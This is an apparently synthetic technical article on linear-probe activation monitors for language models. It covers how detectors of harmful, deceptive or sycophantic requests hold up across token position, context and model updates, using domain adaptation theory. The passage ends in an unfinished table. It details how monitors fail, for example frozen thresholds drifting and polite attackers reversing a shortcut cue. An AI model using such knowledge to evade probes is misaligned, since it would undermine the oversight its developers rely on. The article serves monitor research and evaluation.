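# When Concept Probes Generalize Across Positions, Contexts and Model States

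## Linear probes and the three kinds of change they face

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that text. With language models, the property is usually something an overseer wants to know but cannot safely ask the model about, such as whether an answer is deceptive or a request is harmful. A probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples and adds very little computation to running the model, so developers and auditors have taken an interest in using probes as monitors. But the labelled examples come from one setting, and the monitor runs in others. Users phrase requests in ways the training set doesn't cover, conversations grow long, and developers replace the model with a fine-tuned or compressed successor. Whether a probe still works after such a change depends on the kind of change and on how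 "works" is defined.

### From prompt to activation

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's vector to another's, and the feed-forward part works on each token alone. Both parts add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so after layer ℓ the vector at a given token is

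h(ℓ) = h(0) + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added at that token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. "Activation" below means the residual-stream vector at one layer for one token. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 numbers.

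At each token, attention in these models draws on the previous layer's vectors for that token and earlier ones, but never later ones. Take two prompts from XSTest, a test set that pairs harmless requests with harmful ones containing the same alarming words: "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The tokens are identical through "kill a", so the activations are too, at every layer, and no classifier can tell the two requests apart at the word "kill". The activations can differ only from "Python" and "person" onward. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, gave this as their reason for reading the activation at the end of a statement, the only place where it can reflect the whole statement.

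### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe gives an activation x the score w·x + b. It multiplies each number in x by a weight, sums the products and adds an offset b. Training sets w and b from labelled examples while the model stays fixed. The vector w is the concept direction. Only the component of x along w affects the score, so even a large change in x at right angles to w leaves the score the same.

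The simplest way to get a direction is the difference-of-means method, which subtracts the average activation of the harmless examples from that of the harmful ones and uses the result as w. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (3, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0), and an offset of −4 puts the boundary halfway between the classes. A request with activation (2.5, 7) scores 5 − 4 = 1, which is on the harmful side. The 7 doesn't affect the score because the second number in w is 0.

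Logistic regression fits w and b together. It turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and adjusts w and b until the training labels are as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The resulting direction can differ from the difference-of-means direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, showed that with unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, multiplying the difference-of-means direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together, gives the logistic-regression direction. If the two numbers in the example each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the direction tilts from (2, 0) to (2, −1). The second number carries no information about harm, but it helps to cancel noise in the first. This improves accuracy on data like the training data, but it also makes the scores depend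 on the second number. If that number rises by 3 for every request in some new setting, the tilted probe's scores all fall by 3, while the difference-of-means scores don't change.

Neither method is always better. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two on one model and found that logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, but not sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief.

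A prompt has many tokens, but a monitor needs one score for the whole prompt, so every probe needs a pooling rule. Common choices are to read only the last token, average over tokens, or take the maximum.

### Early results

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without disturbing it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, applied the idea to truth. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a small neural network with three hidden layers (so not strictly a linear probe) on five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the experiment on a larger model and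 got 81% to 83% on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. After they added negated sentences about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts was still only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in plain affirmative sentences. Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner data, pairing short, uncontroversial statements with their negations or opposites. Linear probes trained on both kinds generalized better, especially in larger models. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. These are all early results on single sentences and models from 2023 or before, and later work on truth and lying covers much harder cases.

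### Ranking and thresholds

Accuracy figures like these depend on a threshold, the score above which the probe flags a request. At a given threshold, recall is the share of harmful requests that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful request scores above a randomly drawn harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking has reversed. The scores below are invented. The "source" is the setting in which the probe was fitted, and the "target" is the setting in which it now runs.

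| Request | Label | Score in source | Score in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| B | harmful | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| C | harmful | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| D | harmful | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| E | harmless | 1.4 | −1.1 |
| F | harmless | 0.3 | −2.2 |
| G | harmless | −0.6 | −3.1 |
| H | harmless | −1.8 | −4.3 |

In the source, the harmful request scores higher in fifteen of the sixteen possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request (the exception is that D scores below E), so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. With a threshold of 2.0, the probe flags A, B and C, for a recall of 75% and no false positives. In the target, every score is 2.5 lower. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.94, but the probe flags nothing at the same threshold. If every score had risen by 2.5 instead, the probe would have flagged all four harmful requests and half of the harmless ones.

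Azaria and Mitchell saw this when they tested their classifiers on 245 sentences that the language model had written. At the best layer the AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy with the usual threshold of 0.5 was only 64%, because the classifier labeled most sentences true. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold, 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%.

AUROC can also make a probe look better than it is in use, even when its threshold is up to date. It averages over all thresholds, while a deployed monitor has to run at one with few false alarms. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared three ways of fitting a harmful-intent direction. Their average AUROCs were all between 0.96 and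 0.98, but recall at 1% false positives ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. Developers therefore often fix the false-positive rate first. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), for instance, used a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces (records of an AI agent's work). With that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in new traces.

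### Position, context and model state

Three things can differ between source and target: the token where the probe reads activations, the input around the concept, and the model. A single probe can face all three changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained logistic-regression probes for harmful requests on XSTest, using the average activation over the last eight tokens of each prompt.

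An operator who wants to stop bad requests early might run such a probe on every token as it arrives, which is a change of position. At "kill" the probe must give the Python question and the murder question the same score, because the information that distinguishes them has not arrived yet. Even at tokens where it has arrived, the model may encode it along a different direction. Llorente-Saguer fitted one harm direction on the maximum over a prompt's tokens and another on the last token alone, at the same layer of the same models. The two directions were about 73° apart, where 90° would mean no overlap. Each still ranked requests well under the other's reading rule, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99, so a wide angle does not by itself show that a probe will fail.

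Context is everything about the input except the concept, including topic, wording, language, length, earlier turns of a conversation, and any fictional frame. Tsatsos kept the models and the reading rule fixed and replaced XSTest with prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sound harmful but are benign. Tsatsos concludes that the probes had partly learned the appearance of harm.

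Model state means the model's weights and the numerical format it runs in. A developer may fine-tune a base model into a chat assistant, distil it (train it on text that a stronger model wrote), or quantize it (store each weight in fewer bits). Tsatsos applied the probes unchanged to distilled and instruction-tuned successors of four base models. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03 in any successor.

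In practice, these changes tend to occur together. Chat models wrap the user's words in template tokens that base models lack, so moving a probe from a base model to its chat version usually changes the last token, the surrounding text and the weights. Tsatsos avoided this by feeding every model the raw prompt. Domain adaptation theory divides the same cases differently, by whether only the inputs shift (covariate shift) or their relation to the label also shifts (concept shift).

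### What "generalizes" can mean

Researchers who report that a probe generalizes may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The first claim is that a probe with frozen weights still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. This ranking, which AUROC measures directly, is enough for someone who only wants to review the highest-scoring conversations. The second claim is that the old threshold still works, which is what an unattended monitor needs. Studies test this less often than one might think. Llorente-Saguer, for example, reports recall at 1% false positives but reads it off the curve for the evaluation data, which amounts to choosing a new threshold with labels that an operator may not have.

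The third claim is that a probe retrained on labelled data from the target succeeds. This shows that the signal is present at that layer in a form a linear classifier can use. It does not show that the old probe can detect the signal or that the model uses it. A signal can also be present without the network having learned anything. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits, its random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%.

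A single experiment can support one of these claims and contradict another. Llorente-Saguer took a harm direction from the base version of Gemma-3, a small Google model, and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. The AUROC was a respectable 0.922, but recall at a 1% false positive rate was only 0.175, compared with 0.751 for a direction fitted on the tuned model. The tuned model still had a harm signal, but the old direction missed most of it at that false positive rate.

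Comparing a frozen probe with a retrained one is the standard way to find out whether a signal has moved or disappeared. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that retraining recovered most of the performance that frozen probes had lost after model updates, which suggests that the signal had mostly moved. But the comparison has limits. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as reinforcement learning on a coding task changed the model, while a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. A refitted linear probe can do worse because information was lost or because it has taken a form that no linear classifier picks up. The paper therefore rightly rejects treating the smaller drop as lost information and the remainder as rotation.

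A good retrained probe also doesn't prove that either probe detects the concept. If harmful requests in both settings share a vocabulary, the old and new probes can both succeed by detecting those words. Tsatsos checked for this by comparing the activation probes with a classifier that used only the prompt text. The activation probes outperformed it by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, where the alarming words occur in both classes, and by as little as 0.03 on the second prompt set.

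## What domain adaptation theory says about a frozen probe

Retraining a probe requires labelled examples from the target, and operators often have none. They usually have the frozen probe, the labelled source activations it was trained on, and as many unlabelled target activations as they need. Domain adaptation, a branch of statistical learning theory, studies which guarantees are possible with only these. A "domain" here is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that labels them. For a probe, the inputs are activations, and the source and the target are two domains.

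### The bound and its terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the field's best-known result, an upper limit on a classifier's error in the target:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

Here h is the frozen probe, including its threshold, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates in the source and the target. H is the class of classifiers h belongs to, which for a linear probe includes every combination of direction and offset.

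λ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both settings. Of all the probes in H, let h* be the one whose source error and target error have the smallest sum. That sum is λ. It is small only if one direction, with one offset, serves both settings. Suppose harm raises some number in the activation in the source and lowers it in the target, and nothing else distinguishes the classes. Any probe that does well in one setting then does badly in the other, and with equally large classes λ is 1. But the two settings need not share a direction for λ to be small. If harm shows up only in the first number in the source and only in the second in the target, with the other number near zero each time, a probe that adds the two numbers works in both, although the two concept directions are 90° apart.

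The divergence d_HΔH measures how much the disagreement between two classifiers from H can change from source to target. Two linear probes disagree on the activations that lie between their boundaries. Each pair of probes disagrees on some share of the source activations and some share of the target activations. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs, so it runs from 0 to 2. For example, if every source request with an alarming word is harmful and no other source request is, a probe for alarming words and a probe for harm agree on the whole source. If half of the target consists of questions about killing Python processes, the two probes disagree on that half, so the divergence is at least 1.

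The proof takes three steps:

1. Wherever h is wrong in the target, either h* is wrong too or h disagrees with h*. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target.
2. By definition, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most half the divergence.
3. Wherever h and h* disagree in the source, one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

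The bound is the sum of these terms. If the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.10 and λ is 0.06, the target error is at most 0.21.

The bound limits error at the old threshold but does not apply to ranking, which can stay intact while the error rate rises, as in the earlier table of eight requests.

### Estimating the divergence

Searching all pairs of probes is infeasible, but we can estimate the divergence using a method from Ben-David and colleagues, by training a linear classifier to tell source activations from target activations. If the classifier's error rate is ε and each setting supplies equally many examples, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε). A classifier that can only guess (ε = 0.5) gives a divergence of 0, one that is right 90% of the time gives 1.6, and a perfect one gives 2.

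This estimate is only a lower limit on the divergence in the bound. The trained classifier may not be the best one available, and a single boundary can capture less of the difference between the distributions than the region between two boundaries can. A small estimate therefore doesn't guarantee that transfer is safe. That would require an upper limit on the divergence, which is intractable to compute for linear classifiers.

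Ben-David and colleagues tested the distance estimate on Amazon reviews, classifying them as positive or negative with clothing as the target. For books and DVDs as sources, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound was useless for predicting the error rate. But product types with larger estimated distances did give higher error on clothing reviews. The experiment left out λ, reasonably, because words like "excellent" are positive for any product. Estimating λ properly requires labelled target data, and the paper points out that anyone with enough of it would not need to adapt a source classifier.

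### Why the bound is often empty for probes

If a flat boundary separates all source activations from all target activations, the bound does not constrain the target error. A classifier that flags everything on the target side of that boundary and a classifier that flags nothing disagree on every target activation and on no source activation, so the divergence is 2. The bound includes half the divergence, so it is at least 1, the highest possible error rate.

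This always happens in a small sample. In a space with D dimensions, a linear classifier can separate up to D + 1 points in any way, provided they are in general position, meaning they don't happen to line up. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per activation, so this applies to up to 4,097 examples, far more than many probing datasets have. A developer could split one dataset at random into two halves of 200 prompts and find a classifier that separates them perfectly. The estimated divergence would then be 2, even though both halves came from the same dataset.

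Measuring ε on examples held out from the classifier's training removes this artefact, because ε is then near 0.5 for random halves. But this still doesn't make the formal guarantee useful, because for finite samples the guarantee includes another term that grows with the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a million unlabelled activations from each setting and 95% confidence, that term alone is about 1.4.

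Held-out testing also doesn't help when the settings differ in a way unrelated to the concept. The earlier difference-of-means probe has the direction (2, 0), so it ignores the second number in each activation. Suppose a new chat template adds 10 to that number in every activation. A classifier can then tell old from new without error, even on held-out data, and the divergence is 2, but the probe's scores don't change. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, attribute the problem to the bound having to hold for every classifier in H at once, when an operator cares about only one. They describe the result as "often vacuous in practice".

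A recent experiment on image models had more favourable results. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that score concepts such as "red" or "striped", using what are in effect linear probes on a frozen network, and then choose a class from those scores. They fitted the probes on four sets of images: single synthetic objects, two sets with several objects per image, and abstract patterns. For each pair of sets, they computed 2(1 − 2ε) and compared it with the probes' actual error. The correlation between the two was above 0.9, and the estimate required no concept labels from the target.

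That is good evidence that the estimate can rank sources even where the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. But four datasets give at most sixteen pairs, four of which compare a dataset with itself, and the paper assumes that λ is negligible. The probes also did worse on these images as the visual change grew, and the template example shows that the two don't always grow together.

The error rate can also be misleading. Probes fitted on one of the multi-object sets pointed almost exactly along the true concept directions, with an average cosine of 0.97, but labelled only 70% of concepts correctly on single objects. Probes fitted on abstract patterns had an average cosine of 0.47 but labelled 77% correctly. When Schmalwasser and colleagues fed the scores into a fixed rule for naming the object, the rule was correct 99% of the time with the multi-object probes and 21% with the abstract-pattern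 probes. Most likely, the multi-object probes had good directions but outdated offsets. If so, their λ was small, and a new threshold would have recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues) uses "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Three special cases matter for probes.

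| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | how often each activation occurs | the chance that a given activation is harmful |
| Label shift | how common harmful requests are | the activations that harmful and harmless requests produce |
| Concept shift | the chance that a given activation is harmful | possibly nothing |

Label shift is the mildest kind of shift for a frozen probe. Harmful and harmless requests each keep the same distribution of scores, so AUROC, recall and the false-positive rate don't change. But the share of genuine alarms depends on how common harmful requests are. A probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is right in 99% of its alarms when half of all requests are harmful, and in about 8% when one in a thousand is.

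Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends on what we treat as the input. If the input is the text, most changes of context are covariate shift, because a question about Python processes is equally harmless in every dataset. But a probe's only input is the activation. Fine-tuning can change the activation that a text produces, so an activation that used to occur with harmful requests may later occur with harmless ones, which is concept shift for the probe.

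Even then, the distinction can become meaningless. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, note that concept shift compares the source's labelling rule with the target's at the same input. Where the source has no inputs, its rule is arbitrary, which makes the comparison arbitrary too. If a classifier can perfectly separate source from target activations, the two settings share no inputs, so the comparison is arbitrary everywhere. Chen and Xia instead use optimal transport to match source points with target points, then compare the labels of matched points. This measure is well defined without overlap, but it requires labels from both settings.

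### A shortcut or a different encoding

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a probe may fail in a new setting. The probe may have learned a shortcut, a feature that occurs with the concept in the training data but not elsewhere. Or the model may encode the concept differently there.

When a probe learns a pure shortcut, a direction that works in both settings exists, but the source data didn't distinguish it from the shortcut. So λ is small, and the divergence term accounts for the failure, because two probes that agree in the source disagree in the target. This is compatible with covariate shift. A given activation still has the same meaning, but the target contains many activations of a kind that was rare or missing in the source. Tsatsos's probes fit this description, since they flagged many harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

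If the encoding differs, the meaning of an activation can change, which is concept shift, and λ may be large. But λ can also be small, as in the example with directions at 90°. A single probe can work for both encodings unless they conflict.

Labelled data from both settings can help separate these cases. Retraining on the target alone shows whether the signal is there. Training one probe on both sets and testing it on held-out examples from each gives a rough upper limit on λ. If this pooled probe does well where the frozen one failed, a common direction exists, although the probe may be reading two separate encodings. If the pooled probe does badly while separate probes succeed, the encodings probably conflict. However, poor training data can produce the same result, and may have done so for Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers on negated facts.

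### What reweighting and invariance can repair

Reweighting is the classic remedy for covariate shift. The developer refits the probe on the source data, weighting each example by how much more common its activation is in the target than in the source. These weights come from the classifier that tells the two settings apart. With equal sample sizes, an example that the classifier assigns to the target with probability p gets the weight p/(1 − p). If 950 of the source's 1,000 requests with alarming words are harmful and 50 are harmless, and the target is full of the harmless kind, reweighting makes those 50 count for much more. This can stop the probe from treating alarming words as a sign of harm, but the fit then depends heavily on 50 examples.

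Reweighting works only where the source contains examples like those in the target. If the settings are perfectly separable, every source example gets a weight near zero. Reweighting also can't correct for a change in how the concept is encoded, because every source activation still encodes it the old way. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs pairs of tasks that can't be told apart using the available data, where reweighting greatly improves the classifier for one task and ruins it for the other.

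One family of invariance methods requires labelled data from several source settings and searches for a direction that predicts the label equally well in all of them. This should rule out shortcuts whose link to the label varies between settings. Karlekar and colleagues argue that this approach addresses shortcuts but doesn't help when settings encode the concept differently, because forcing one direction on all settings discards whatever is specific to each.

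Their own results suggest that it doesn't reliably fix shortcuts either. In one test, probes read from GPT-2 whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. In training, 95% of singular subjects came in simple phrases and 95% of plural ones in phrases with a relative clause. At test time the researchers reversed these proportions. The accuracy of ordinary logistic regression fell from 93.2% to 19.2%. Three established invariance methods, IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO, scored 20.6%, 22.3% and 13.2% after the reversal. The shared direction found by the paper's own method, CARE, was right 99.4% of the time before the reversal and 84.5% after it, so a better single direction did exist. Its two error rates add up to about 0.16, so λ is no higher than that, even though the standard probe's target error was 81%.

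The other family uses unlabelled target data. It transforms the activations until a classifier can no longer distinguish source from target, which drives the divergence towards zero, and then fits a probe on the result. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave a one-dimensional example of how badly this can fail. Source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −½. Target inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1½. A rule that assigns label 1 to everything between −½ and 1½ is correct in both domains. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes the two sets identical, both filling the interval from 0 to 1, but label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Every classifier's source and target error rates then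 sum to exactly 1, so a perfect source classifier is wrong on the entire target. For that classifier, the first two terms of the bound are zero, but λ has risen from 0 to 1.

Up to a constant, this transformation is the same as subtracting each setting's average. This centring corrects a probe whose scores have all drifted by the same amount, but unlabelled activations alone don't show whether that drift is the only change.

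Label shift causes a separate problem. If the transformed activations have the same distribution in both settings, any probe flags the same share of requests in both. Where half of the source and a thousandth of the target are harmful, that share must be wrong somewhere, and the two error rates sum to at least 0.499. Zhao and colleagues proved a general inequality that also covers imperfect matching:

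ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²

The inequality holds when the labels differ between settings at least as much as the features do. The Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 to 1. In the example, the inequality gives about 0.15, which is weaker than the direct argument but still rules out good performance in both settings. The researchers also trained such a network to transfer between three collections of digit images with different digit frequencies. Target accuracy rose within ten iterations, then declined while source accuracy kept rising.

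Removing all trace of the setting can also discard useful information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes this point about these methods in general. The method is appropriate only if some representation keeps the label information and drops the rest.

### Why unlabelled activations are not enough

These failures have a common root, which a short argument brings out.

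1. The operator has labelled source activations and unlabelled target activations, and nothing else.
2. There are two possible targets with exactly the same distribution of activations. Every activation that is harmful in one is harmless in the other.
3. Any procedure for choosing a probe receives the same data in both cases, so it chooses the same probe, or, if it involves chance, each probe with the same probability.
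4. On every activation, that probe is right in one target and wrong in the other. Its two error rates sum to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

More unlabelled data or a better algorithm makes no difference. The only way to avoid this result is to reject the second premise by ruling out one of the targets in advance. Labels reverse in role play and long conversations, and a partial reversal is enough to cause the problem. If the labels differ between the targets on 30% of activations, the probe's error rates on the two targets sum to at least 0.3.

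Covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on the source will work on the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give an example in which source points lie at the odd multiples of a tiny step ξ, all with label 0, and target points lie at the even multiples, all with label 1. No point occurs in both sets, so no point's label changes and covariate shift holds. For classifiers that consist of a single threshold, the divergence is only ξ, yet the threshold that is perfect on the source is wrong on nearly the whole target. In this example λ is not small. The paper proves that, without target labels, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift with only a small divergence or only a small λ. Covariate shift is also a much weaker assumption than it sounds, because the same activation almost never occurs twice in realistic data, so nearly any pair of labelled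 samples is consistent with it.

Every workaround therefore requires an assumption about labels the operator hasn't seen. Trusting the frozen probe because the divergence is small requires assuming that λ is small too. Reweighting requires covariate shift, overlap between the settings, and a great deal of data. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, though most of those examples can be unlabelled. Training on many settings requires assuming that one classifier does reasonably well in all of them. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) places no other condition on how the settings relate.

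Mishra and Liu build on a method that bounds the error of one given classifier rather than every classifier. It trains a "critic", a second classifier that agrees with the first as often as possible in the source and disagrees with it as often as possible in the target. The difference between the two disagreement rates replaces the divergence in the bound. The method assumes that the classifier's error rises from source to target by no more than its disagreement with the critic does, and that a single labelling rule covers both settings, so that λ is zero. In their experiments, the resulting bounds were tighter than earlier ones and still reliable. But when a linear probe is trained on fewer examples than dimensions, a linear critic can agree with it on every source example and disagree with it on every target example, which makes the bound vacuous again.

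Another approach, "testable learning", allows the algorithm to reject a target sample instead of returning a classifier. This is a sensible option for a monitor, but it cannot detect reversed labels, because any test on unlabelled activations gives the same result for both targets in the argument above. Its guarantees also require an assumption that links the labels in the two settings.

The remaining option is to label some target data. A hundred random labelled examples are enough to estimate a frozen probe's accuracy to within about ten percentage points, with no assumption about how source and target are related. Retraining takes more examples. In the Amazon setting, with 1,600 features, source data should in theory stop being useful once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples. For rare harms, the difficulty is finding harmful examples to label. If one request in a thousand is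 harmful, a random sample of a hundred has a 90% chance of containing none.

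## When an old direction still separates the classes

The error bound is so loose because it holds for any pair of distributions. If we assume that a frozen probe's scores follow a bell curve within each class, we can calculate its AUROC in the target exactly. The calculation shows why some large changes in activations barely lower a probe's AUROC while others reverse its ranking.

### The AUROC of a frozen probe

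Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of harmful and harmless requests in the target. The gap between the classes is Δ = μ₁ − μ₀. We assume for now that both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each number in the activation and the covariance of each pair. The frozen probe has weights w and offset b.

1. The average score is w·μ₁ + b for harmful requests and w·μ₀ + b for harmless ones. These averages differ by w·Δ, which matrix notation writes as wᵀΔ.
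2. Within each class, the scores have variance wᵀΣw.
3. Draw one harmful and one harmless request at random and subtract the harmless score from the harmful one. The difference has mean wᵀΔ. Its variance is 2wᵀΣw, because the variances of two independent draws add up.
4. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero. For a bell curve, that is Φ(mean ÷ standard deviation), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

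Therefore

AUC = Φ(wᵀΔ / √(2wᵀΣw))

The separation, d′ = wᵀΔ / √(wᵀΣw), is the difference between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations of the scores. The AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), so a separation of 0 gives 0.5, 1 gives 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 3 gives 0.98. A negative separation gives an AUROC below 0.5.

The offset b cancels in step 3, and multiplying w by a positive constant changes nothing either.

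Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derive the formula without assuming equal covariances, taking Σ to be the average of the two classes' covariance matrices. Only the scores have to be Gaussian, which is a much weaker condition than Gaussian activations because each score sums thousands of numbers. When they checked this condition on real probes, skewness (lopsidedness) was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases, and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) was within ±1 of the Gaussian value in 79%. Departures of that size have little effect on AUROC but a larger one on recall at a very low false-positive rate, which depends on the tails.

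### A rotated gap

Suppose each activation has two uncorrelated components, each with variance 1, so Σ is the identity matrix I. The probe has w = (1, 0). In the source, the gap is (2, 0), so d′ is 2 and the AUROC is 0.92.

If the gap turns by 30° without changing length, it becomes (1.73, 1). The separation along w falls to 1.73, and the AUROC falls only to 0.89. Turning the gap by an angle θ multiplies the probe's separation by cos θ, which falls slowly at first. The AUROC is still 0.76 at 60° and reaches 0.5 only at 90°.

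A monitor with a strict limit on false alarms loses more. *On the Optimal Combination of Elliptically Distributed Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy* credits Su and Liu (1993) with the formula for recall at any given false-positive rate, which they derived for combinations of medical tests. When the classes have equal covariances, recall is Φ(d′ − z), where z is 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the 30° turn lowers recall from 37% to 28%, even with a newly chosen threshold.

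The angle alone doesn't determine the loss, because a gap can also change direction by growing perpendicular to w. If fine-tuning adds (0, 1.15) to the original gap of (2, 0), the gap again points 30° away from w, but its component along w is still 2 and the AUROC is still 0.92. Probes on real models can also keep more of the available separation than cos θ predicts, as Tsatsos found when moving probes to distilled models.

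### A shifted average

With the gap still at (2, 0) and average scores of −1 for harmless requests and +1 for harmful ones, a threshold of 0 gives 84% recall and a 16% false-positive rate. If a change in the model lowers every score by 2, the averages move to −3 and −1. The AUROC remains 0.92, but recall drops to 16%. Moving the threshold to −2 restores the original rates.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the same effect across 16 updates of public language models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update, then kept the probe and threshold unchanged. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of one standard deviation in the scores of harmful prompts is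 enough to cause this fall in recall.

Scores can also rise, as they did between the base version of Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned successor, where the false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12% and recall from about 40% to 79%. An operator who tracked only recall would have thought the probe had improved. AUROC fell by 0.0058, its largest change in any of the 18 tests (two of the updates had a second dataset). The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of these tests and at least halved in one, but an AUROC alarm using criteria from Duan's work on model updates would not have gone off in any of the 18.

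A change in spread can have a similar effect. Suppose harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with the threshold at 2.33. Multiplying all scores, harmful and harmless, by 1.5 preserves every ranking but raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 6%. Shire and Kim tested whether the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores could account for the changes they saw. In 22 combinations of update and layer, the false-positive rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5. The mean and standard deviation together reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 17 of these, while the mean alone did so in only nine. Moving the threshold by the change in the mean will therefore often fail to restore the intended rate, but an operator can still find a suitable threshold by scoring new harmless prompts.

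### A reversed cue

In the last example, the probe learned partly from a shortcut. The first number in the activation encodes harm, with a gap of 1 between the classes. The second encodes rudeness, with a gap of 2 because harmful requests in the training data are mostly rude and harmless ones mostly polite. With Σ = I, both difference of means and logistic regression give the direction w = (1, 2). The separation is 5/√5 = 2.24, and the AUROC is 0.94.

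In the target, attackers are polite, while frustrated ordinary users are rude, so the gap is (1, −2). The harm component still adds 1 to wᵀΔ, but the rudeness component now subtracts 4. The separation is −3/√5 = −1.34 and the AUROC is 0.17. Reversing the probe's sign would make it rank requests better, even though the model's encoding of harm has not changed.

The probe can become useless before the relation between rudeness and harm fully reverses. If rudeness had no relation to harm in the target, the AUROC would be 0.62. It falls to 0.5 when the rudeness gap is −0.5, a quarter of its original size in the opposite direction. A probe that used only the first number would score 0.76 in both settings. But a developer who selects probes by source AUROC would reject it, because the probe with the shortcut scores clearly higher on the training data.

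The table compares the three examples, with the source threshold halfway between the class averages in each.

| Change | Frozen AUROC, source → target | Recall at the old threshold | False-positive rate | Retrained AUROC in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
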